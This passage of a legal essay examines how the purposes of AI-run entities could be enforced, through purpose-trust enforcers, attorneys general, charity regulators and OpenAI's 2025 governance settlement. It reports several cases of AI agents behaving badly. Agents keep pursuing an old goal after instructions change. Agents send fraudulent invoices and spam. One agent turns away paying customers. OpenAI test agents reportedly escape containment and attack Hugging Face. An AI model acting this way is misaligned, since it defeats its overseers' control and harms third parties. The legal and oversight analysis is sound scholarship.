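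Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions partway through, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. An AI-run entity could therefore face the reverse of the problem with model updates. A court could approve a new purpose and the directors could rewrite the instructions to match, but the agent could keep pursuing the old purpose.

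More recent evidence from programming is encouraging. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested agents that spent hours building computer games, typically making from hundreds to more than a thousand model calls. An AI reviewer judged that 96 to 100 percent of the sampled steps still served the assigned task. On the largest projects, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal. This resembles case (c), where only the means change. However, the agents had detailed specifications, and nobody was trying to talk them out of the task.

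None of these scores measures legal breach. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the available measures of drift as early and not standardised. These measures also compare an agent's behaviour with its instructions, so an agent with a perfect score could still be in breach if its instructions misstated the entity's purpose.

### AI agents in charge of small businesses

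Trials with real businesses are less controlled, but they show how agents handle money and customers. In all of them the goal was profit and humans kept ultimate control, so none directly tests loyalty to a charitable purpose, though they are more informative about care.

After a poor start, Anthropic's shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks with newer models, better tools and compulsory checks on prices and delivery times. It was still easy to mislead. The shopkeeper and the AI chief executive above it were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law banned such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security job it had no authority to offer, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage.

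Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that experiment, later opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the shop's agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna later forgot the policy it had written, then dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

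Some agents have behaved badly while pursuing the goal they were given. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. A charity whose agent raised money this way would be breaking the law while trying to serve its purpose.

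In the largest of these trials, which began on November 30, 2026, three current models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all 15 lost money over 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, largely because of advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too literally. Andon Labs concluded that it had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent instructed to preserve the river archive's endowment could reach the same conclusion every year, and its accounts would look healthy while the archive stayed closed.

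## The enforcer appointed under a purpose trust

A closed archive's accounts can look healthy if its bank balance is growing, so someone has to compare them with the archive's purpose. If the purpose is not charitable, that job falls to the appointed enforcer. The offshore jurisdictions of the Cayman Islands, Jersey and Guernsey have detailed rules for enforcers. Lawyers call trusts under the Cayman rules STAR trusts, after the Special Trusts Alternative Regime. Guernsey's rules came into force in March 2008, a month after Heape's article on the draft.

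### Appointment and eligibility

The settlor usually names the first enforcer in the trust document. Under the *Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984*, a non-charitable purpose trust is invalid unless its terms provide for an enforcer and for a successor whenever the office is vacant. Guernsey has the same rule, and Guernsey Registry's *Trusts Legal Arrangement* adds that the trust must be in writing. Because the rule concerns only what the document contains, a trust with these provisions stays valid while the office is vacant, although the trustee must then get it filled.

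Heape thought invalidity too drastic, since a court could appoint an enforcer instead. Under Cayman law, according to Carey Olsen's *A guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*, the trustee can ask the court to do so once a STAR trust has gone 30 days without a suitable enforcer. Heape notes that the Cayman regime also penalizes trustees who neglect this duty, which the Guernsey draft did not.

Almost anyone can be the enforcer. The law firm Bedell Cristin identifies one restriction in Jersey, that the enforcer cannot also be a trustee of the trust. Mourant's *Guernsey* gives the same rule for that island, and Mondaq's *Charitable trusts and Guernsey* explains that the settlor may serve as enforcer there. In the Cayman Islands the enforcer can be the settlor, a beneficiary or a company. These rules, which were not written with AI agents in mind, would apparently let a founder appoint a company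 run by the same agent whose decisions the trustee follows.

Cayman law requires at least one trustee of a STAR trust to be a licensed trust company unless the court allows otherwise, so a founder could not simply make a memberless LLC the sole trustee.

### Duties, documents and the power to sue

A Jersey enforcer has a statutory duty to enforce the trust's non-charitable purposes. Carey Olsen's *A guide to non charitable purpose trusts in Jersey* (2024) describes the work as monitoring the trustees and being ready to take them to the island's Royal Court. In Guernsey the duty is expressly fiduciary, so the enforcer must be loyal to the purpose and not use the office for personal advantage.

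In a STAR trust, the settlor can give an enforcer a right to sue, a duty to sue, or both. If at least one adult beneficiary of sound mind has the right, nobody needs to have the duty. A trust purely for a purpose has no beneficiaries, so it must have an enforcer who has a duty to sue and is fit and willing to act. Every STAR enforcer also owes a fiduciary duty to help ensure that the trustee carries out the trust properly, unless the settlor excludes it.

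An enforcer needs documents to do the job. A STAR enforcer normally has the same right to information as a beneficiary, and can inspect and copy trust documents. Voisin Law's *Jersey Non-Charitable Purpose Trusts* says that an enforcer's access in Jersey has the same limits as a beneficiary's. Guernsey lets trustees keep their deliberations and reasons confidential, subject to the terms of the trust and any court order.

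Guernsey's parliament approved changes to the island's trusts law on May 20, 2026, and officials are now drafting the legislation. *Trusts Law Amendments* (2026), from Guernsey's Committee for Economic Development, proposed extending the law's confidentiality protection to enforcers, covering papers the trustee has given them and papers about their own decisions. Trustees might share more with an enforcer who cannot be forced to disclose it, but outsiders would find it harder to learn whether the enforcer was doing anything.

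If the trustee breaches the trust, a STAR enforcer has the same remedies as a beneficiary and uses them on behalf of the trust. A personal remedy requires the trustee to pay for the loss out of its own money. A proprietary remedy recovers the trust's property, sometimes from a third party who received it. A seller who dealt honestly and gave fair value can normally keep the price.

### Pay, removal and replacement

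A Jersey enforcer may not profit from the office unless the law, the terms of the trust or the court permits it. Voisin Law notes that trusts usually provide for a professional enforcer's fees. If the settlor forgets to include them, the enforcer must supervise the trustee unpaid. The Guernsey reforms will give licensed professional trustees, but not enforcers, a default right to reasonable pay from the trust. A STAR enforcer can recover expenses from the trust fund as a trustee could, which helps to fund a lawsuit but does not pay the enforcer for bringing it.

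A Jersey enforcer can resign by written notice to the trustee, but a resignation intended to help a breach of trust has no effect. If a trustee in Jersey or Guernsey has reason to think that the enforcer is unfit, incapable or unwilling to act, the trustee must ask the court for a replacement. This safeguard relies on the person the enforcer is supposed to watch.

### Who else can go to court

In Jersey and Guernsey, people other than the enforcer can also apply to the court. In Jersey, the attorney general can apply, as can anyone else the court permits. In Guernsey, those who can apply include the settlor and His Majesty's Procureur, the island's chief law officer. Mourant's *Amendments to Guernsey's trusts law* reports that the 2026 reforms will also let "trust officials" apply without permission. These officials include protectors, whom settlors often appoint to approve or veto what trustees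 do.

Under Cayman law, only the enforcers of a STAR trust have standing to enforce it. A beneficiary who is not an enforcer cannot sue the trustee for breach and usually cannot see the trust's documents. Some settlors want this because it keeps relatives from learning about the family's wealth or spending it on litigation. The rule also prevents a dispute that Heape foresaw in Guernsey. If a trust is "for the cultural education of my grandchildren", the grandchildren and the enforcer might each claim the right to enforce it. In a STAR trust, only the enforcer has that right. But if the enforcer is passive, nobody else has a claim against the trustee, and their best hope is to have the court appoint a better enforcer.

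In the G Trust litigation, according to Collas Crill's *STAR Enforcer* (2025), two brothers ran a business whose shares were held in a Hong Kong trust. After one died, the other arranged for the shares to move to a STAR trust. The widow, a beneficiary of both trusts, challenged the transfer in a Hong Kong court. The Cayman rule did not prevent this, because she argued that the shares should never have entered the STAR trust. Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) describes a February 2024 judgment in which Justice Ian Kawaley discussed the enforcer's role.

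The enforcer's most notable move was to ask the Cayman court to make the widow and her daughters, who were beneficiaries, pay the other parties' costs because they had breached its confidentiality orders. The judge found the breaches flagrant but not disgraceful enough to justify a costs order. He later praised the enforcer for encouraging a settlement. The enforcer was trying to protect the fund, which is a proper use of the office but differs from holding a trustee to a purpose.

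### AA v JTC

A second Cayman case concerned a pure purpose trust. The trustee, JTC (Cayman) Limited, held shares with rights that were central to the trust's purpose, and the trust deed obliged it to exercise those rights as the enforcer instructed in writing. The enforcer, whom the court called AA, had decided what instruction to give, but he asked the court to approve the decision first because it was "momentous". Trustees often seek such approval, which lawyers call a blessing, to protect themselves from later claims that they acted wrongly.

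Section 48 of the Cayman Trusts Act lets "any trustee or personal representative" ask the court for advice but does not mention enforcers, so it was unclear whether an enforcer could ask too. In the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands' 2024 decision *In the matter of AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited*, Justice Kawaley read section 48 together with section 102, which gives enforcers a trustee's right to seek the court's opinion when they perform their duties. The court's procedural rules also listed enforcers among the possible applicants. He therefore held that AA, the enforcer, had standing.

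He then applied the test for trustees from an English case, *Public Trustee v Cooper* (2001). It has four questions:

1. Does the enforcer have the power to make the decision?
2. Has the enforcer genuinely concluded that it furthers the trust's purpose?
3. Could a reasonable enforcer reach that conclusion?
4. Does the enforcer have a conflict of interest that should prevent approval?

AA met all four requirements. He had deliberated carefully, taken legal advice and disclosed his potential conflicts. The test requires only a reasonable decision, not the best one. The judge gave his approval at the hearing on February 12, 2024, and published his reasons in April because AA's lawyer knew of no earlier judgment on the point. Approval does not protect an applicant who obtained it by fraud, wilful concealment or misrepresentation.

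The case makes the office of enforcer safer to hold, and lawyers have welcomed it as a sign that courts take enforcers seriously. But AA was giving the trustee orders, and an enforcer with that much power needs supervision too. The court supervised AA only because AA asked it to. Neither this case nor the G Trust involved an enforcer suing a trustee for neglecting a purpose, which is the kind of suit needed if an AI-run entity drifts from its purpose.

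### The American rules

The Uniform Trust Code covers enforcers in much less detail. Section 408 allows a trust for an animal's care that ends when the animal dies. Section 409 covers other non-charitable purposes, and Hawaii's statute is one version of it. Under both sections, as in Hawaii, the trust's terms can appoint the enforcer, and the court can appoint one if they don't. Section 408 also lets anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but section 409 gives no similar right to people who care about the trust's purpose. Neither section deals with the enforcer's pay or access to documents, so the settlor's lawyer has to address both.

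Under both sections, if a court finds that the trust has more money than its purpose requires, the surplus goes to the settlor or the settlor's successors unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. This gives heirs a reason to read the accounts, although they hope to find a surplus.

A section 409 trust also becomes unenforceable after 21 years, or whatever period the state has chosen instead. A founder who wants a permanent entity would probably prefer Delaware, where section 3556 of Title 12 permits non-charitable purpose trusts without the 21-year limit and the founder can choose the enforcers in the trust's terms.

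### Crawford's case for stricter rules

In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026), the law professor Bridget Crawford argues that the beneficiary principle was always a practical enforcement device, which ensured that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. On this view, purpose trusts are an understandable response to the limits of the old rule, and the main question is whether their enforcers do the job as well as beneficiaries did.

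Crawford is skeptical of purpose trusts, arguing that as the law has moved from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out settlors' wishes, trusts have lost the people who held rights under them and trustees have gained discretion. Crawford also objects to the effect on the distribution of wealth, since money tied to one person's chosen purpose can't be used for anything else. The extreme case is a trust to maintain an AI companion forever, which Crawford thinks current law most likely permits. Unlike a pet trust, which ends when the pet dies, this trust could continue for as long as the money lasts, because software can be copied to new machines, and it need never benefit a human.

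Crawford would reclassify and rename purpose trusts, impose stricter fiduciary duties and more oversight, and limit how long the trusts last and how much property they can hold.

Defenders of settlors' freedom point out that people may spend their own money on eccentric projects while they are alive, and see little reason to forbid the same spending through a trust if someone can enforce it. Hayton argues that the settlor's intention should count in deciding whether an enforcer has standing, and Heape finds this persuasive in principle. STAR trusts also have public uses, such as supporting an opera house or a political cause that falls outside the legal definition of charity. A settlor with a charitable purpose can use one too, and choose an enforcer who may act faster than an attorney general.

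This is a good argument for allowing purpose trusts, but it does not justify weak supervision. A settlor who cares about a purpose should want an enforcer who is paid and supervised. Of Crawford's proposals, more oversight would therefore do the most to limit drift. Stricter duties for trustees would add little if nobody sued over the duties they already have. The real conflict between the two sides is over a time limit, which would stop a dead settlor from controlling property indefinitely but would also end a useful archive that was working well.

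### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The AI company Anthropic uses a Delaware purpose trust in its governance. The trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission of developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither the company nor the trust is an ownerless AI-run entity, because people run both and the company has shareholders.

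The trust's power comes from a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors accountable to someone other than stockholders. It describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees are financially disinterested, and under the published design they eventually select a majority of the board.

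The trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined them.

If the trustees neglected the mission, Anthropic could sue them, and so could groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the company for long enough. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who advised the company and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, names both as enforcers. Neither is a natural defender of humanity's interests. Once the trustees have selected a majority of the board, those directors would decide whether the company should sue the trustees. Stockholders are more independent, but they have a clearer reason to sue over lost profits than over a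 neglected mission. A member of the public who thought the trustees had failed would have to persuade the company or the stockholders to sue.

Anthropic expects the trustees to make most amendments to the trust by agreement with either the board or the other stockholders. But the company also describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently override or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details.

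The trust's published design weakens the charge that it is powerless, since electing most of a board is real power, but the worry about amendment remains. If the founders or another group held enough votes to deny a supermajority, they could block a change that the trustees opposed, but this would protect the trust only while that group supported it.

### An enforcer for the river archive

Suppose the donor in the river-archive example had put the $10 million into a STAR trust, with a licensed trust company as trustee and a retired hydrologist as enforcer. The trustee follows the AI agent's proposals, and the hydrologist has a duty to enforce the purpose.

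In case (a), where the agent spends $2 million on computers, the hydrologist could demand the accounts and ask what the machines were doing. The answer would give the hydrologist grounds to sue. After the trustee sold the computers that the archive didn't need, a court could make it cover the remaining loss with its own money. If the hydrologist heard about the purchase beforehand, the court could stop it.

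An appointed enforcer could help most in case (b), where the agent has taken most of the records offline and is saving the income. A court might not find a breach for several years, but the hydrologist could ask the trustee for a plan after the first year and apply to the court for directions if there was none. An enforcer who only reads the annual accounts would miss this, so the hydrologist would have to try using the archive.

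Going to court would be expensive, and the enforcer's costs would normally come out of the archive's money, so a sensible enforcer would start with a letter. In the G Trust litigation, the costs connected with a two-day hearing about who should pay costs exceeded $1 million, enough to run the archive for more than three years.

The switch to satellite data in case (c) is lawful, so the hydrologist would only need to check that the trustee had tested the new measurements against the old ones. If the donor had required records from the gauges, the trustee might need to apply to the court to have the trust reformed. According to Carey Olsen's guide, the trustee makes that application, but the hydrologist could ask the court to hear arguments for staying closer to the donor's wishes.

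The donor could also borrow an idea from *AA v JTC* and let the enforcer order the trustee to suspend or replace the agent. This would be much quicker than a lawsuit, and the hydrologist could ask for the court's blessing before using the power. But if the hydrologist also chose the new agent, any later complaint about that agent would be partly a complaint about the hydrologist's own judgment.

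## The attorney general and the charity regulator

The hydrologist can act only because the donor appointed one. If an entity is a charity, the attorney general can enforce its purpose even when the founding document names nobody to do so. A free public archive probably counts as charitable because it advances education.

### A power inherited from the Crown

The English attorney general enforced charitable gifts on behalf of the Crown, the protector of charity. American states eventually took over this role, but early American courts did not always uphold charitable gifts. In *Philadelphia Baptist Association v. Hart's Executors* (1819), the US Supreme Court refused to uphold a gift for training Baptist ministers, largely because it believed charity law rested on an English statute of 1601, which Virginia had repealed. Historical records later showed that English courts had enforced charitable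 trusts before 1601. In *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* (1844), the Court accepted this and upheld a bequest for a school for orphans.

State statutes now set out the power. The Uniform Trust Code gives a state's attorney general the rights of a beneficiary in any charitable trust run mainly from that state. California also has the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. In an agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) relied on this act for its authority to supervise charitable trusts, protect their assets and make nonprofits follow their articles. The act also covers nonprofits formed in other states if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so it deals with the attorneys general of both states. An AI-run charity registered in one state with a bank account in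 another could be in the same position.

### How a case runs

A case usually starts with a filing or a complaint. Many charities send annual financial reports to the state, and some must give notice of large transactions. A California nonprofit corporation, for example, has to tell the attorney general 20 days before it sells substantially all its assets. Complaints come from employees, former directors, donors and journalists. Anyone can complain, but the attorney general decides whether to act.

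If the office is interested, it asks for documents. It can back the request with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for records or testimony that it can serve without first filing a lawsuit. It then usually tries to negotiate before suing, since a settlement is cheaper than a trial and can include promises that no court would have ordered.

OpenAI's plan to restructure went through every stage except the suit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the plan. Campaigners wrote to Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Another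 group filed a petition accusing OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust. OpenAI (2025) replied to that petition in May, telling Bonta's office that it was complying with the law and would continue to do so.

Delaware hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse OpenAI's recapitalization. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it dropped that part after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". OpenAI gave formal notice of the final transaction on October 10 and 13, 2025, and signed an agreement with California two weeks later.

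Few charities attract this much attention. The river archive would file its annual report and probably get no response. In case (a), where the agent spends $2 million on computers, an official who read the report might notice the purchase and ask about it. In case (b), where the agent closes most of the archive and saves the income, the attorney general would probably learn of the problem only if someone who used the records complained.

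### Only charitable property

The attorney general's power to enforce a purpose extends only to charitable property, so anyone can keep an AI-run entity outside that power by giving it a purpose that is not charitable. Crawford's example of a trust to maintain an AI companion forever would be outside the power, as would Smith's trust for a city's lost cats, if Smith is right that the trust is not charitable.

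A founder could also deprive the entity of its public enforcer by accident. English law requires a charity's purposes to be exclusively charitable, and American law is broadly similar. Suppose the tenants' foundation has a second purpose, "to develop the capabilities of the managing agent", which lets the agent spend money on itself. If a court reads this as an end in itself rather than a means of helping tenants, the whole entity may lose its charitable status, and with it the public enforcer.

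In California, any entity that accepts money solicited for charity holds that money in a charitable trust. If a memberless LLC's agent raised money online for tenants' legal advice, the attorney general could sue over those donations. The trust would not cover the LLC's trading profits unless the founder had dedicated them to charity too.

Attorneys general also have powers over entities that are not charities. They can enforce consumer protection law, and Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate for abuse or misuse of its powers. But an LLC that pays its bills and deceives nobody probably does not abuse or misuse its powers just by ceasing to pursue its purpose. Jersey's attorney general is better placed to act, because the island's trusts law also lets the office apply to the court over a non-charitable purpose trust.

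### The Charity Commission for England and Wales

In England and Wales the attorney general still represents charity in court, but the Charity Commission, a specialist regulator dating from 1853, carries out most of the oversight. It keeps a register of about 170,000 charities and supervises them under the Charities Act 2011.

The Commission's main advantage over an American attorney general is that it can do a great deal without going to court. Once it has opened a statutory inquiry and found misconduct, mismanagement or a risk to the charity's property, it can freeze bank accounts, suspend trustees and appoint an interim manager to run the charity. It can later remove the trustees, who can appeal to a tribunal. To sue as the attorney general could, the Commission needs the attorney general's consent.

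These powers would suit an AI-run charity unusually well. An agent can spend money much faster than a court can hear a case, so the power to freeze an account quickly is valuable. An interim manager could also stop using the agent without anyone first proving what caused its behaviour.

The Commission's record shows that strong powers do not ensure effective regulation. It registered the Cup Trust in 2009 with a single trustee, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. The trust took in £176 million through what was in substance a tax avoidance scheme, claimed £46 million in tax relief and gave about £55,000 to charitable causes. The Commission looked into the trust but closed the case in 2012 after concluding that the trust was legally a charity because its written purposes were charitable. It opened a statutory inquiry in 2013, after newspapers exposed the scheme. That year the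 National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending, found that the Commission was not regulating charities effectively.

The Commission then became more active. It opened 64 statutory inquiries in the year to March 2014, up from 15 the year before, and the audit office's later reports found improvement. Its investigations can still be slow. In June 2022 it opened an inquiry into the Captain Tom Foundation, a charity named after a war veteran who had raised money for the health service, and it published its report in November 2024. The report found that the veteran's daughter and her husband had repeatedly benefited personally. The Commission had already disqualified both from serving as charity trustees.

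The Cup Trust is the more worrying precedent for AI-run charities. The Commission compared the trust's founding document with the legal definition of charity and was satisfied, although hardly any of the money was reaching a charitable cause. An AI-run charity could easily pass the same check, since its founder would write the purpose clause with the definition in mind.

### Denmark's supervision of foundations that own companies

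In Denmark, public oversight depends on the entity's legal form, not on whether its purpose is charitable. Many of the country's largest companies belong to foundations that have no owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, and the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. Denmark has more than a thousand of these commercial foundations. The founder permanently gives up the property, and a board runs the foundation under a charter that states its purpose, which may simply be to own and develop a company.

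The Danish Business Authority supervises most Danish foundations that run businesses. It can demand information, order a board to correct a breach and remove directors who are plainly unfit. A board needs official permission to change the charter. The authority checks that the board has obeyed the law and the charter, and leaves business decisions to the directors. A separate agency supervises foundations that do no business, so it would probably supervise the river archive.

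A Danish foundation that owned an AI-run café would have a public supervisor even if its only purpose was to keep the café open. This would close the gap that American law leaves when an entity's purpose is not charitable. The foundation would also need a human board, and the supervisor could question and remove its members.

There is more evidence about how well these companies perform than about how well the authority supervises their foundations. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), studied more than 100 Danish companies with foundation owners. Earlier research had found such companies about as profitable as others. Hansmann and Thomsen found that the companies did better when their managers were more distant from the foundation's, for example when different people sat on the two boards. They suggest that a separate foundation board behaves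 more like an owner. But they measured financial performance, and a company can be profitable while its foundation neglects the purpose. Nor can their study isolate the authority's effect, because all the foundations were subject to it.

The Danish model is better for non-charitable AI-run entities because its supervisor has jurisdiction from the start. England's Charity Commission has stronger emergency powers, but it would have to establish that the entity was a charity before it could use most of them.

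### What OpenAI promised in 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity that controls a business. Its structure resembles a Danish foundation's, but attorneys general supervise it. In the 2025 restructuring, its for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public benefit as well as to profit. The nonprofit kept control through a special class of shares. California's attorney general recorded the terms in a memorandum of understanding dated October 27. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day with largely the same commitments.

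The business has the same mission as the nonprofit. On "safety and security issues", its directors must consider only that mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. On other questions they can still weigh profit. The rule is part of the business's certificate of incorporation as well as a promise to the state.

The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the business gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the business's, but may attend the business's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The first chair was Zico Kolter.

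The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the business
- a change to the business's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the business's directors, or materially reduces its other special rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The last of these benefits California's economy more than it benefits humanity. The 21 days start only when the attorney general has received all the material facts. The office can hire experts to review the proposed change, and the nonprofit must pay the office's reasonable costs. The memorandum does not expressly give the attorney general a veto over the change. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it.

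For routine supervision, members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior people from the business must be available every quarter. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and progress towards the mission. The business must also publish a progress report at least once a year. The duty to reimburse costs covers reviews of the four changes but not this regular monitoring, so the state pays for the work most likely to reveal a gradual departure from the mission.

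Disputes over the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement alone. California's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having provided accurate and complete information, and the attorney general reserved all other rights.

The memorandum is useful to an enforcer mainly because its terms are specific. Proving that OpenAI had failed to benefit "all of humanity" would be very difficult, but a judge could easily tell whether it gave 21 days' notice or moved the committee out of the nonprofit. The attorney general of a state with an AI-run charity could ask for similar terms, such as a human committee with power to suspend the AI agent, and notice before the charity replaces that agent.

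### Objections to the settlement

The coalition Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission.

Its most serious objection is that the two boards have nearly the same members. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the business's directors, but this power means little if the directors would be removing themselves. The memorandum required that, within a year, one director besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took that seat in September 2026. According to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, 2 of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sit only on its board.

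The attorneys general have a partial answer. The committee's chair is independent of the business's board, and directors who serve both entities must attend annual training on their duties to each. A majority of the business's directors must also be independent of its management, though that board decides who qualifies. The training can remind directors of a conflict without removing it. Hansmann and Thomsen's findings suggest that it would have been worth negotiating for more distance between the boards, even on purely commercial grounds.

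Not For Private Gain also objects to the limits of the mission-only rule. The mission and profit could conflict over lobbying, which the rule doesn't expressly cover. The committee's powers depend partly on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published. Other shareholders can remove the business's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. And the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the business's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt the committee to approve a release too soon.

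It is less clear whether the attorneys general gained or lost power. Their authority over charities reaches OpenAI's business only through the nonprofit. The nonprofit used to manage that business and now has fewer powers over it, so in that respect their oversight has narrowed. Not For Private Gain answers its own concern by noting that the attorneys general now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask questions. It quotes Jennings saying that Delaware's office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

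This is a fair defence if the offices use what they negotiated. Some criticism also overstates what the memorandum requires. *OpenAI Report Card* says that the nonprofit must staff and resource the safety committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such term. The omission is a weakness, since a few part-time directors cannot examine every model by themselves. An attorney general who thought the committee too small would have to argue that the directors had breached their general duty of care.

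### California's suit of November 2026

The first major test of this supervision came in July 2026, nine months after the settlement, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. California opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware also served a subpoena, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

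California Attorney General Bonta sued the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them under strict control. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

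The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither is charity law. The opening allegations concern danger and deception, and do not rely on OpenAI's charitable mission or the memorandum. Charity law could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. The case is in the San Francisco court that the memorandum designates for disputes, but that does not make it a claim under the memorandum.

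These grounds let the state sue the business directly, without showing that the nonprofit's directors failed in their duties. The state can also seek restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties, which Xinhua puts at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order would matter more for the mission than the penalties. Any penalty against the foundation would come out of charitable property, which the attorney general is supposed to protect.

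OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with the attorney general. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated. The complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) also reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The allegations remain unproven, but if this description is accurate, the office had not got the information it needed from the regular meetings in the memorandum.

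A charity case over the same events would involve different questions. The safety committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so a court could examine what the committee knew about the tests and whether it considered stopping them. Under the mission-only rule, the business's directors could not defend weak safeguards by arguing that stronger ones would have cost too much or slowed a product. The attorney general would have to prove a breach of the duty of loyalty or care, and the directors would probably reply that they had relied on expert staff.

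## Donors, trustees and others with a special interest

Elon Musk, a private donor, took a claim based on OpenAI's charitable mission to trial before California sued the company on other grounds. Besides the attorney general, courts let a few private people enforce a charity's purpose. Many of them must show a special interest, meaning a stake in the charity distinct enough from the general public's to give them standing. States disagree about what counts as a special interest, but they grant standing most readily to the people who run the charity.

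### Trustees and directors

In the early 1960s, a Los Angeles college held more than $1.5 million for charitable purposes. Most of its trustees wanted to turn it from a school of osteopathy into one of conventional medicine. Three of the 26 objected and sued the other 23. The attorney general, who had not agreed to the suit, argued that only he could bring one.

In the California Supreme Court's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), Justice Roger Traynor rejected the argument that only the attorney general can sue. He reasoned that an attorney general may never hear of a breach, and has other duties that make it a burden to sue in all but the most serious cases. Trustees are few and have a duty to manage the charity, so letting them sue would not expose it to harassment. The attorney general would still be a party to the case and could speak for the public.

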